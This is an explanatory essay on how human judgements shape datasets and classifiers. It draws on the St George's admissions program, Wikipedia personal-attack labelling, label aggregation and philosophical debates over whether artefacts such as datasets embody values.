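# How datasets and classifiers carry human values and judgements

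## How human judgements get into a dataset and a classifier

A dataset is a collection of items, such as texts, images or case files, that people gather to train or test a computer model. A classifier is a trained model that assigns new items to categories, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. Platforms use classifiers to find abusive posts, and employers and lenders use them to sort applicants. People had to decide what counts as an abusive post or a promising applicant before any of these models could work. Some philosophers and computer scientists think the finished dataset or classifier can hold values, while others think it only shows the effects of values that people hold.

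### An admissions panel in software

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to make the first cut among applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his fellow assessors picked people for interview and wrote rules that imitated their choices. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. By 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings, according to the British Medical Journal's editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (1988). By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

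The application form had no question about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It gave worse scores to applicants it classed as non-Caucasian, and to women. *A Racist Episode* (Collier, 2020) describes how Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, passed an open door in November 1986 while an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered the same candidate first as a white man, which gave a score of 19, and then as a non-white woman, which gave 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans told him that the first version would get an interview and the second would not.

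Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. Four days after the report, a minister told Parliament that the school had accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, *St. George's medical school*, 1988).

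IEEE Spectrum reports that the Commission found weights of 15 points for a non-European name and 3, on average, for being a woman. The magazine describes these as deductions, but on Collier's screen, points against an applicant raised the score. The magazine probably has only the direction wrong, since the two weights add up to 18, exactly the difference between 19 and 37.

From outside, the school looked good because about 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) partly explains this by reporting that 37% of non-Caucasian students had got in through clearing, the late round that fills leftover places once exam results are out, against 11% of Caucasian students. Good grades were apparently getting people in after the program had rejected them. The school said it had no idea that the program used race, but according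 to Collier, Evans had raised the matter in 1984 and his manager told him to keep it confidential.

The BMJ's editorial said the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. That is mostly fair, though with a correlation of 90–95%, the program could have given race more or less weight than the panel did. Franglen told an internal review that the rules on name and birthplace came from past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. But in Collier's test, race and sex together made the difference between interview and rejection.

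Assessors retire and sometimes change their minds, but the program at St George's kept applying the panel's old habits to every applicant. Once it did all the screening, there were no new panel gradings to compare it with. Automation also helped the Commission prove discrimination, because its investigators could find the bias in the code.

### Labels, scores and thresholds

Franglen wrote his rules by hand. A developer today would probably use a learning algorithm to find the weights from the old applications. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, warn that such algorithms can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers.

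The answer attached to each item is its label, and the model learns to predict it. For the medical school, the label would be the panel's decision on whether to interview the applicant. Where no past decisions exist, developers pay or ask people, called annotators, to supply the labels. The trained classifier usually gives each item a score, often between 0 and 1. Someone then sets a threshold, the score above which an item counts as belonging to the category. This procedure doesn't test whether the labels were right, so a model that perfectly predicts a prejudiced panel's decisions is rated as fully accurate.

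A preference dataset records which of two or more AI answers people, or other models, judged better. Chatbot developers use it to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kind of answer that won those comparisons, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. The annotator's judgement enters as a choice between answers. Asking for a choice instead of a rating changes what is measured, because comparing two answers and rating one on a scale capture related but distinct judgements, as Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus*, their survey of annotator disagreement.

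### Where people decide

The history of most datasets is harder to trace than that of the admissions program, but Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) documented theirs unusually fully in *Ex Machina*. They wanted to measure personal attacks across 63 million comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia, too many for people to read.

The team first chose to study personal attacks because Wikipedia has a policy against them. Other teams working on online conversation have chosen hate speech, abuse or toxicity, and a comment can fall under one of these and not another. The team then chose the categories for labelling comments. A model cannot learn a category from labels that leave it out. Annotators could tick an attack on the recipient, an attack on a third party, a quoted attack, some other attack, or no attack. For training, the team reduced these to attack or no attack. *A benchmark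 for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) lists seven categories, including threat, insult and identity attack, in the archive of Civil Comments, a defunct platform for comments on news sites.

The choice of comments to label strongly affected what the classifier learned. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, annotators found attacks in only 0.9%, too few for a classifier to learn from. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia's administrators had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments around each block. The attack rate in this group was 16.9%. Around 97% of the attacks in the combined dataset came from this second group, so the classifier learned to recognize attacks almost entirely from users whom administrators had already blocked. The team later estimated that fewer than a fifth of attacks lead to a warning or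 a block within a week. If administrators tended to overlook some style of abuse, the classifier had few examples of it.

The team chose the wording of its question by trying several versions on 1,000 comments and keeping the one that produced the most agreement. This is sensible, but a question can produce agreement by leading people to avoid the hard cases. Layout matters too. Kern and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, built five versions of a screen for labelling offensive language and hate speech in tweets, and trained models on the answers. One version gave the worst models for offensive language and the best for hate speech. The researchers suspected an order effect, because the hate speech button came first in the list, but they had not yet tested this. People also label an item differently when asked about its features than when asked whether it breaks a rule, as Balagopalan,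 Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms*.

Wulczyn and colleagues had 4,053 crowd workers identify personal attacks. They admit that they knew little about these workers, whose idea of a personal attack may have differed from that of Wikipedia's editors. Each worker first had to score at least 70% on a ten-question test that the team had written, so the researchers' own idea of an attack helped determine who could take part.

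Language models increasingly do the work of annotators. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, which differed in details such as whether the model saw one tweet at a time or six. A careful researcher could have defended any of the designs. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Repeating a single design with a single model usually gave nearly the same labels, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have missed this variation.

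Models can also introduce quirks that human annotators mostly lack. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 5.5 with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of it. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same comment with "they" in place of "you".

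### Ten annotators and one comment

Suppose ten annotators read a comment and six call it toxic. The developer needs one label, and combining the answers into one is called aggregation. The usual methods are a majority vote, which gives "toxic", and an average, which gives 0.6.

Suppose six of ten annotators judge a comment toxic and four disagree. A majority vote gives it the same label as a comment that all ten found toxic, so the label doesn't record the disagreement. An average records the split as 0.6, but not who voted which way. The score is the same whether the annotators split at random, the six were all women and the four all men, or the six were all newcomers and the four all regulars. Both methods also discard the annotators' reasons and count a hesitant yes the same as a confident one.

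Now let annotators who said "toxic" change their minds, one at a time.

| Answers | More than half needed | At least half needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 toxic, 4 not | toxic | toxic | 0.6 |
| 5 toxic, 5 not | non-toxic | toxic | 0.5 |
| 4 toxic, 6 not | non-toxic | non-toxic | 0.4 |

When ten raters split six to four on whether a comment is toxic, two changed answers from the majority reverse the label and move the average by 0.2. One changed answer produces a tie, and the label then depends on how somebody chose to treat ties. Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic when at least half its raters do. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020), a study of bias in toxicity classifiers, also treats a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic.

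Other rules differ more from a simple majority. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) used Wikipedia comments that annotators had rated on a five-step scale from very toxic to very healthy, with "neither" in the middle. A comment counted as toxic if it had at least three toxic votes and more toxic votes than healthy ones. Three annotators out of ten could therefore make a comment count as toxic if the other seven chose "neither". The same comment would be non-toxic under a rule that required at least half of the votes to be toxic.

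Two annotators could plausibly change their answers. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. If each of our ten independently had a one-in-four chance of reversing their answer, a second round would produce a majority for "non-toxic" about 23% of the time and a tie another 27%, so the six-to-four label would survive only about half the time. Real annotators don't reverse their answers at random, and the rate surely varies with the comment, but close votes are fragile. Labels from smaller groups are more fragile still, because with four raters, one person can flip the label. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* gives ten annotators per comment for the news archive, whereas Yue and Vance report that two-thirds of the comments have four.

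Wulczyn and colleagues tested how discarding the size of the majority affects a model. They trained the same kinds of model on majority labels and on the fraction of annotators who judged a comment to be an attack. The models trained on fractions were better, even at predicting the majority label. Their best model ranked a random attack above a random harmless comment 96.6% of the time when trained on fractions and 95.9% when trained on majority labels. The gain was small, but it appeared in every comparison they made.

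The choice also changes what a score means, although the number looks the same on a moderator's screen. A model trained on fractions gives 0.6 when it predicts that six in ten annotators would object. A model trained on majority labels gives 0.6 when it estimates a 60% chance that a majority would object.

The last human judgement is the choice of threshold, the score above which a comment counts as an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues wanted an accurate count of attacks overall, so they chose 0.425, where the number of wrongly flagged comments equals the number of missed attacks. Their best model was trained on the fraction of annotators who called each comment an attack, so a comment that scored 0.43 was counted as an attack even though the model predicted that most annotators would disagree. This does little harm when counting attacks, but a moderator who used the same threshold to punish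 individual users would be relying on a decision the team made for another purpose.

### Cause, effect and content

People who call a dataset or a classifier "value-laden" may mean that people's values shaped it, that it has good or bad effects, or that it holds values itself.

In *On "Value-Laden" Science* (2021), the philosopher Zina Ward distinguishes four relations between values and choices in science: values can motivate a choice, justify it, cause it, or be affected by it. Her chapter *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* gives an example of the causal kind. Keira wants to save money, so she lists the ten cheapest dogs at the shelter, and her son Randall picks the cutest. Keira's frugality shaped Randall's choice although he never thought about money. An engineer who downloads a finished dataset is in much the same position as Randall, because somebody else has already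 narrowed the options.

The values that shape a dataset or classifier may not predict its effects. Franglen's stated aims were speed and consistency, but applicants still lost interviews. Probably nobody wanted a language model to treat "you" as an insult, but a platform that relied on Haiku's labels would flag friendly replies. Conversely, a group could build a dataset around strong convictions, but it would have almost no effect if nobody used it.

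The claim about content is harder to settle, because evidence about causes and effects does not decide it. If every assessor at St George's had sincerely given up the old prejudice by 1986 while the program kept running, two people could agree on the program's causes and effects and still disagree about whether the prejudice remained. One might say that it was still there, in the fifteen points. The other might say that the school no longer had any prejudice, only a piece of arithmetic that it ought to switch off. Ward's scheme does not settle this disagreement, because it describes how values bear on choices, not what values are.

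Three views differ on whether and how values get into a dataset or classifier. On the neutrality view, only people have values, so a dataset or classifier cannot contain any. On the embodiment view, an object can contain values through its design, its features or the actions it invites. On the value-choice view, values enter as people build the model, because the data are limited and people must use their values to make the choices that evidence alone cannot settle.

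## The view that values belong to people and not to objects

Most philosophers of technology reject the neutrality view, though many engineers take it for granted. The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave its fullest defence in 2014, arguing that technological artefacts, the objects people make to do a job, do not contain values. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, by a person or a group, that motivates action. A clinic manager who thinks patients should wait less and hires another nurse for that reason has a value in this sense. The clinic's booking software may shorten the queue, but it does not endorse anything, and it would run just as smoothly if someone set it to lengthen the queue.

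### Pitt's argument

Anyone who accepts that definition will struggle to see how an object could have a value. Pitt also has an argument about evidence, which Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs in three steps:

1. If artefacts contain values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
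3. Therefore artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt never defends step 1 directly. Miller suggests that it comes from Pitt's pragmatism, which holds that a distinction means nothing unless drawing it makes some practical difference. If nobody could ever detect values in a bridge, whether it had any would make no practical difference.

Pitt makes a real concession with the "trivial sense" in step 3. Suppose engineers must choose between a proven method of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper one that might be less safe. The finished ceiling reflects how they weighed money against safety. Pitt accepts this, but replies that people weigh such things in all their decisions, so the example shows that human decisions involve values and shows nothing special about ceilings. He could say the same of the threshold Wulczyn and colleagues chose.

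The argument depends mostly on step 2. Pitt defends it by challenging the other side's most famous example, a set of low bridges on Long Island.

### The bridges on Long Island

Robert Moses directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some two hundred overpasses above Moses's parkways were deliberately built low, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. Buses could not pass under them, so people who depended on buses, including many poor and Black New Yorkers, could not take the parkways to Moses's park at Jones Beach.

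Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to two conversations. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, told Caro that he had once measured a parkway bridge at eleven feet. Only Shapiro's account concerns what Moses wanted, and Joerges found no earlier source for it. He also noted that American parkways excluded buses and trucks anyway, that Long Island already had a railway and plenty of ordinary roads, and that higher bridges would have cost much more.

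The ban on buses is a weaker objection than Joerges thinks. If Moses did want to keep buses out for good, he had a reason to build low bridges as well, since a later official could lift the ban far more easily than rebuild the bridges.

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, doubted the story until he measured 20 of the original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway and 20 on other parkways of the time. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) reports that Moses's were substantially lower, and that Campanella concluded Shapiro had told the truth. Other historians disagree, and Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked* quotes two of them from a Washington Post fact check. Peter Shulman notes that a bus today is about 9 feet 10 inches tall and that the highest clearance among the parkways Campanella compared was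 about 10 feet 3 inches, so buses might have struggled there too, though he admits he doesn't know how tall buses were in the 1920s. Kenneth Jackson says that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, attributed their height to cost, and that people could always reach Jones Beach by train and bus. According to a post on the SIGCIS mailing list, the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper discussed publishing a bus timetable on its own as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published".

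Campanella's measurements are good evidence that the bridges were unusually low, but they can't show why. Shapiro and Vollmer gave conflicting accounts of the reason, and we have both only at second hand. Joerges, who nonetheless calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel", wrote in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), a reply to Woolgar and Cooper, that he never meant his own version to be definitive.

Pitt's challenge is to point to the value in the drawings of one of these overpasses. The height might seem a candidate, but it is a number like the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one a human value and the other a measurement. The physical bridge consists of bricks and stones, and he asks of the values in it, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?"

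The historians' dispute makes this challenge harder to answer. On Shapiro's account, Moses wanted to keep people out, while on Vollmer's, the builders wanted to save money. Anyone who thinks the racism is in the bridge has to say that it is there if Shapiro is right and absent if Vollmer is right, even though the bridge is physically the same in both cases. Pitt can say that the difference is in what Moses wanted.

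He has two further arguments for step 2. The first is that people see different things in the same object. At Virginia Tech's football stadium, the university president sees prestige, the players see a step towards a professional career, and the students see everything they like about the place. If the stadium contains values, it is unclear whose they are. The second is that objects can have effects that go against the values people claim to find in them. Low bridges might have led manufacturers to sell lower buses, which would have taken Black families to the beach anyway.

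### Labels without endorsements

The argument applies easily to data. A dataset of comments is stored as a string of ones and zeros, and on screen it might appear as a column of comments with a 1 beside each attack and a 0 beside everything else. The 1 is a number, like the height on the drawing or the dates that the next column may hold. Some annotators disapproved of some comments, but their disapproval isn't a property of the file.

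Pitt's question about the stadium also applies to labels. When six of ten annotators call a comment toxic and the developers store a 1, that 1 might stand for the disapproval of the six, the developers' belief that a majority is enough, or the platform's policy against abuse. A neutralist does not have to choose between these interpretations, because on the neutralist view the values belong to the people involved and not to the label.

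The same labels can also serve opposite purposes. A platform can train a filter on them, treating the annotators' answers as correct. A sociologist can train the same kind of model on the same labels to study the annotators' prejudices, such as by testing whether it scores a harmless comment as more toxic when the comment mentions a particular religion. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry making a version of this point: "No object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself". Fry's examples include GPS, which began as military technology and now helps people deliver pizzas.

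The sociologist's project is awkward for Pitt, though. It works only if the labels reveal something about what the annotators valued, but according to step 2, nobody can identify values from an artefact. His best reply is probably that the labels are evidence of values that exist outside them, as a footprint is evidence of a foot.

### Who takes the blame

Pitt also has a moral motive. He thinks people who find values in objects are excusing themselves. "You can't blame the machine", he writes, because a person chose to use it. Many people share this worry about software. A lender who tells an applicant that "the model turned you down" makes the decision sound as if nobody made it. In the St George's case, a neutralist would blame Franglen, the school and the manager who told Evans to keep quiet, since all of them could have acted differently and the program could not. Talk of a "racist program"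 might have let them treat prejudice as a fault in the equipment.

Miller replies that neutrality also provides an excuse. Arms companies say they only supply neutral tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as someone who had handled the technical side of buildings and left politics to others. A company that sells labelled data could similarly say that it supplies the labels and its customers decide how to use them.

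Miller seems right about this, and in any case a view can be true even if people abuse it. Holding people responsible also doesn't require the neutrality view. Heyndels thinks that artefacts can embody values but that only human beings are the proper targets of blame, including designers who did not know about a harm but should have.

### Miller's objections

Miller attacks step 1 by separating whether a value is present from whether anyone can recognize it. A blind woman who collects memorabilia of great archers might be unable to tell a good archer from a bad one, yet the archer in front of her may still be excellent. Miller adds that values in objects often have their effect because people don't notice them. A law barring Black visitors from the beach would probably have met opposition, but few drivers wonder about the height of a bridge. Bars between the seats of city benches stop homeless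 people from sleeping on them, but most passers-by don't notice this.

These are good observations, but Heyndels shows that they don't refute step 1. Pitt only needs somebody to be able to identify the values. A person who can't program could not tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer might. The blind collector could perhaps judge an archer by how steadily she draws the bow or how she talks about the sport. A counterexample would be a value that is present in an object but that nobody could ever identify. It is hard to see how anyone could offer one, since they would first have to know that the value was there.

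Miller's other objection is that Pitt rules out values in objects by definition, because he defines a value as an endorsement that motivates action. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, in terms of what people desire or care about or how things ought to be. He also points out that people can value things without acting on them. For example, he can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any.

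The charge of circularity is fair, but it doesn't show that Pitt is wrong, because Miller's definition only leaves the question open. A classifier ranks comments by score, but a program that sorts comments by length also ranks them, so Miller needs a further argument to show that the toxicity ranking is itself a value and not just a product of one. Miller bases such an argument on the physical features of objects and how long they last.

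Heyndels finds a simpler mistake in the definition. A value is what people endorse, not the act of endorsing it. If two judges both believe in fairness, there are two endorsements but only one value. So even if a file endorses nothing, that doesn't settle whether it can fit or violate fairness, just as a law can be unfair without having opinions. I think this is the most damaging objection to the short version of the neutrality view, which infers that objects contain no values simply because they endorse nothing.

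### Bricks and purposes

Heyndels traces the whole dispute to how people describe artefacts. When Pitt asks what colour a value is, he is treating a bridge as a physical object with a mass, a shape and a location. A description of that kind leaves out values, but it also leaves out purposes and defects. A hammer whose head flies off at the first blow is a bad hammer, but nobody could tell that from a list of its physical properties without knowing what hammers are for.

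Researchers can find out what things are for. Biologists established that the heart pumps blood, and historians argue about Moses's bridges by weighing testimony and comparing measurements. Historians may fail in a given case, but Heyndels points out that calling such work impossible dismisses an established discipline. Purposes can also be good or bad. If researchers know that a city put spikes on a bench to keep homeless people off it, and that the spikes mostly do that, then in Heyndels's view they have identified a moral value from an artefact, so step 2 is false. Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a single possible bridge that embodied one would refute him, even if Winner got his history wrong.

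Datasets fit this account well. A 0 beside a death threat is a mistake only because the dataset is meant to pick out attacks. Developers who call a comment "mislabelled" are already describing the dataset by its function.

A neutralist can accept all this and still say that the function is a fact about people's plans. "The bench embodies hostility to the homeless" would then be shorthand for "the city built it to keep them off". Heyndels's view is close to this, since he traces the values in artefacts back to human intentions or culpable neglect. The two sides may agree on every fact about benches and bridges and disagree only about how to describe them.

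They differ more when nobody intended the result. Heyndels borrows Miller's example of an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. He thinks such a camera can go against the value of fairness by adding to existing inequality, even if its designers meant no harm. Pitt would presumably call this a bad effect and look for the person who failed to test the camera. In many of the troubling cases in machine learning, the developers likewise wanted something harmless and got something else.

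### What a neutralist should expect of datasets

Suppose an analyst receives a set of labelled comments without the annotators' instructions, the accompanying paper or the name of the group that made the set. If step 2 is right, the analyst should not be able to work out what the makers ranked as better or worse. If analysts can regularly do so, neutralists can still appeal to the footprint, but they will have given up the claim that values leave nothing in the object for an investigator to find.

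Neutralists should also expect the effects of a dataset to depend mainly on who uses it and why. Suppose one platform wants heated debate and another wants calm, and both train filters on the same labels. The two filters should differ roughly as much as the platforms' aims do. If both filters instead delete the same harmless comments, for reasons that neither platform chose or noticed, the platforms' values will leave much of what happened unexplained. No experiment can refute Pitt's definition, because it is a definition, but it would do little to help someone find out why the comments disappeared.

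## The view that an object can hold values after its makers have gone

Defenders of the embodiment view would look for part of the explanation in the dataset. They think a file can keep serving a value, or working against one, after its makers retire or die, without wanting anything. They disagree about what makes this possible, and a rule that works for dikes and speed bumps may work badly for a column of labels.

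Suppose a web forum pays annotators to label 100,000 comments as attacks or harmless, to train a filter that protects its members from abuse. Some members write in a dialect that none of the annotators speaks, and the annotators mark many friendly comments in it as attacks. Nobody at the forum notices, and the forum later closes, but the dataset stays online for anyone to download.

### Designing for a value

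Kroes and van de Poel (2014) give the fullest account based on design in *Can technology embody values?* They concede to Pitt that bridges and all other artefacts would have no values if a value had to depend only on an object's physical properties, whatever its relation to people. But people also value things for their own sake because of a relation. Someone may treasure their mother's wedding ring because it was hers, even if it is physically just like another ring in the shop. This example doesn't yet answer Pitt, because the jeweller didn't design that relation into the ring. Kroes and van de Poel therefore ask whether the properties that designers give an object can be the source of such a value.

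The main example for this view is a sea dike. A dike keeps the sea off the land behind it, which is almost the same as keeping the people there safe, and engineers and lawmakers set its requirements with safety in mind. A knife's function, by contrast, is to cut. Cutting bread may help to keep somebody healthy, but health is not part of the knife's function.

On their definition, an object embodies a value if its designed properties have the potential to contribute to that value in appropriate circumstances, and have that potential because somebody designed the object for that value. A pacemaker so badly made that it tends to kill patients does not embody concern for human life, however much its designers cared. Because the properties need only have the potential to contribute, the value an object embodies may differ from the one people realize by using it. A speed bump embodies traffic safety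 even on a racetrack, where drivers take it as fast as they can.

The forum's dataset meets the definition because its makers labelled the comments to protect people, and a filter trained on it catches plenty of real abuse. The dataset therefore embodies safety from abuse, and still does after the forum closes, because neither the labels nor the reason for making them has changed.

The Wikipedia comments that Wulczyn and colleagues labelled are a harder case, because the team wanted to measure how common attacks were. Kroes and van de Poel discuss a similar case, the hygrometer, which measures humidity. A museum can use one to protect its paintings, but that is not the hygrometer's function, so it does not embody the value of protecting them. By the same reasoning, two datasets with identical labels could embody different values if one team wanted to filter out attacks and the other wanted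 to count them.

The philosopher Michael Klenk bases an objection on awkward cases like this one. Tollon (2021) explains in *Artifacts and affordances* that, for Klenk, the trouble is that nobody can observe a designer's intentions directly. Many different intentions could lead to the same feature, and a second engineer can make an identical object for another purpose. Such duplication is more likely with datasets than with dikes, because anyone can copy a dataset in seconds. Klenk also objects that the account fixes an object's value at the design stage, so later users cannot change it. Tollon adds that if values depend so heavily on intentions, they seem to be in the designers' heads, which is roughly what Pitt said.

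Kroes and van de Poel have an answer to Tollon. They think people have reason to abhor the gas chambers of the concentration camps, in addition to their reasons to condemn the designers. If the chambers had been unable to kill anyone, only the reasons to condemn the designers would remain. This shows that an object's capacities matter, but it does not explain how two identical files could hold different values.

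### Values that nobody intended

The 2014 chapter leaves open whether the forum's dataset also embodies unfairness to the dialect speakers, because a note calls its conditions sufficient without saying whether they are necessary. Van de Poel gave a firmer answer in 2020, when he extended the account to AI systems. He considers a recommender system that regularly puts its customers in echo chambers, although its designers only wanted to serve them. In his view, the system does not embody untruth, because nobody designed it for that. He still requires intention because a bread knife would otherwise embody killing. But he adds that when a harm keeps recurring, the designers acquire a duty to prevent it, and the system then fails to embody the opposite, positive value.

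On this view the dataset lacks fairness but contains no unfairness. A bread knife also lacks fairness, but unlike the dataset, it doesn't cause people's comments to be deleted. Van de Poel could reply that the forum had a duty to be fair and the knife's maker had no comparable duty. That reply explains the difference between the two objects by their makers' duties, even though the dataset's makers have gone.

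His extension is more helpful where it covers more than the file. He argues that an AI system includes institutions, artificial agents and technical norms as well as technical artefacts and the people who work with them. He uses "institutions" to mean rules that people follow, such as a policy that moderators must read a comment before banning its author. Artificial agents are programs that act and adapt on their own, like a moderation bot that learns from users' reports. Technical norms are the rules in code that govern such agents, such as one that stops the bot from deleting more than fifty comments an hour.

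A system embodies a value if it serves that value because people designed some of its parts to do so. The forum could therefore have run a fair system on its biased dataset by having a dialect speaker review every deletion. When the forum closed, it lost the reviewer but the dataset stayed online, so anyone who downloads it now gets the bias without the review.

Artificial agents can also lose the values that their designers gave them. If hostile users reported their victims often enough, a moderation bot might learn to delete the victims' comments. Van de Poel calls this "disembodying" a value, and he wants people to keep monitoring and redesigning such systems. He also holds that artificial agents cannot put values into anything, because they have no intentions. If a language model labels the data and treats the word "you" as a sign of abuse, the result may be harmful, but on his account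 it does not embody a value.

### Features that need a justification

Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. This test does not mention the designers' intentions. The furnaces of the Nazi death camps, which Miller discusses at length, are an example. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster, and they did not keep the ashes of different people apart. A crematorium that returned ashes to families would have had no reason to mix them.

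A dataset is almost entirely information, so a neutralist might say that any value belongs to the message and not to the object. Miller answers a similar objection about road signs. A warning sign has to be legible and show up in the headlights of passing cars, and a flashing sign that distracts drivers from the danger does not embody safety, whatever its message. A filter likewise needs labels stored next to the right comments, in a form that a program can read, as well as somebody's opinion about abuse.

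The forum's filter needs the labels to protect people from abuse, which is a value-laden function. But the labels have other reasonable justifications, such as helping a linguist study insults. The dataset as a whole may therefore fail the test, although some of its details could pass. If the labels marked rude comments about the forum's owner as attacks and equally rude comments about members as harmless, the pattern would be hard to justify except as a way of sparing the owner. An analyst could find that pattern without knowing who made the dataset.

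The test also helps with Pitt's question of whose values an artefact would hold when so many people take part in making it, because applying the test doesn't require an answer. For example, the labels would favour the owner whether the owner demanded it or a nervous manager arranged it.

The test doesn't settle the case of the dialect, because the wrong labels do not help the filter do its job. Miller says in a note that his principle gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition, and that it does not cover colour film. Early colour film captured light skin tones well and dark ones poorly, and the standard card for calibrating colours showed a white woman. Miller thinks the film's makers built in tacit judgements about what their users needed, which is plausible, but his principle doesn't establish it.

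### Why it matters that objects last

Miller argues that artefacts hold values in more than Pitt's trivial sense, because artefacts last. The New York subway, for example, has many staircases and few lifts. Its builders could have planned for disabled passengers, but adding access now would mean digging up much of the system and moving water pipes and power lines. The subway can therefore remain inaccessible even if everyone now in charge wants to change it.

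Software can be nearly as hard to change. In 2015 a 30-year-old Commodore Amiga still controlled the air conditioning at 19 schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and replacing it would have cost at least $1.5 million. Old programs also contain odd lines that fix forgotten problems, so engineers hesitate to remove them.

Unlike a subway, which lasts because it is hard to dig up, a dataset is easy to edit, and anyone can open the forum's file and change a 1 to a 0. Its labels last because people copy them and forget the reasons behind them. An engineer who finds "away home, you daft lump" marked as an attack does not know whether to change the label, because the annotators may have misread a joke or may have known something about the conversation. Relabelling everything would be expensive, and correcting one copy would leave the others as they were.

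The argument from endurance rebuts the charge of triviality, but it does not show that the values are in the object. Lead pipes keep poisoning people long after the plumbers have died, and nobody concludes that the pipes have values. Pitt could likewise describe the subway's stairs as a lasting effect of old priorities, though he would have to admit that this effect, unlike an opinion, remains when people change their minds.

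### What a dataset invites people to do

Klenk's own account relies on affordances rather than on the designers. The psychologist James Gibson used this term for the actions that an environment offers to a creature. A desk affords writing to an adult and shelter to an animal. According to Tollon, Klenk thinks that artefacts embody values if they enable valuable actions. What an object affords depends on the user and the circumstances, but it is not a matter of opinion. Klenk compares it to being red. Red things are those that look red to normal observers in normal conditions, and they stay red when nobody is looking. On this account, an object's value can also change, because the circumstances can change.

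The forum's dataset affords training a filter, but a troll could also use it to collect insults, or a student to practise statistics. If every possible use counted towards an object's values, the dataset would embody a jumble of values and the bread knife would embody killing. Two of Tollon's additions help with this problem. The first separates meaningful affordances from merely relevant ones, according to the person's history and concerns. A forest path may be just a way out to one walker and the way home to another. The second grades affordances by their force. An AK-47 and a small handgun both afford killing, but the AK-47 affords it more strongly. Defaults can also have force. Tollon cites a 37% increase in participation among eligible private-sector workers in the UK after workplace pensions became opt-out.

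Force is a useful idea for datasets because makers often influence later users through the form in which they publish. If the forum released one majority label per comment, along with a script that trains a filter in a single command, most people who downloaded the dataset would probably train that filter. A researcher could not find out from the dataset which comments had divided the annotators. The forum may have given no thought to either effect.

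Klenk's account handles the dialect case better than its rivals do. The dataset makes moderators more likely to delete harmless comments by one group, even if nobody intended this. The account's weakness is its focus on users. The dialect speakers never use the dataset, and the moderators may not know that they are treating anyone unfairly, so asking what is meaningful to the moderators would miss the problem. Force is a better guide, because an analyst could compare how often moderators delete such comments with and without the filter.

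### Three cases that divide the accounts

The accounts also differ when somebody finds a new use for the dataset. For example, an employer might download it and train a model to reject job applicants who have posted "attacks" online.

| Case | Kroes and van de Poel | Miller | Klenk, with Tollon's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intended the bias against a dialect | Open in 2014; in 2020 van de Poel says it embodies no unfairness | The principle gives no verdict | It embodies unfairness if it makes unfair deletions likelier |
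| An employer uses the dataset to vet applicants | It keeps its original value unless the new use amounts to a redesign | The principle finds no new value, because the labels already have another justification | Its value can change with its users and circumstances |
| Nobody uses the dataset | It still embodies safety from abuse | It can still embody a value if people could use it | It still affords the same actions, but their force and meaning depend on future users |

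In the employer's case, Van de Poel distinguishes unusual use from redesign. An employer who quietly vets applicants with the dataset is only using it in an unusual way. If the employer publishes instructions so that other companies can do the same, the dataset has a new plan for its use, which Van de Poel treats as a kind of redesign. The dataset could then come to embody a different value even if its labels stay the same. This weakens Klenk's complaint that values are fixed at the start, but it makes the dataset's value depend on whether the employer shared the method.

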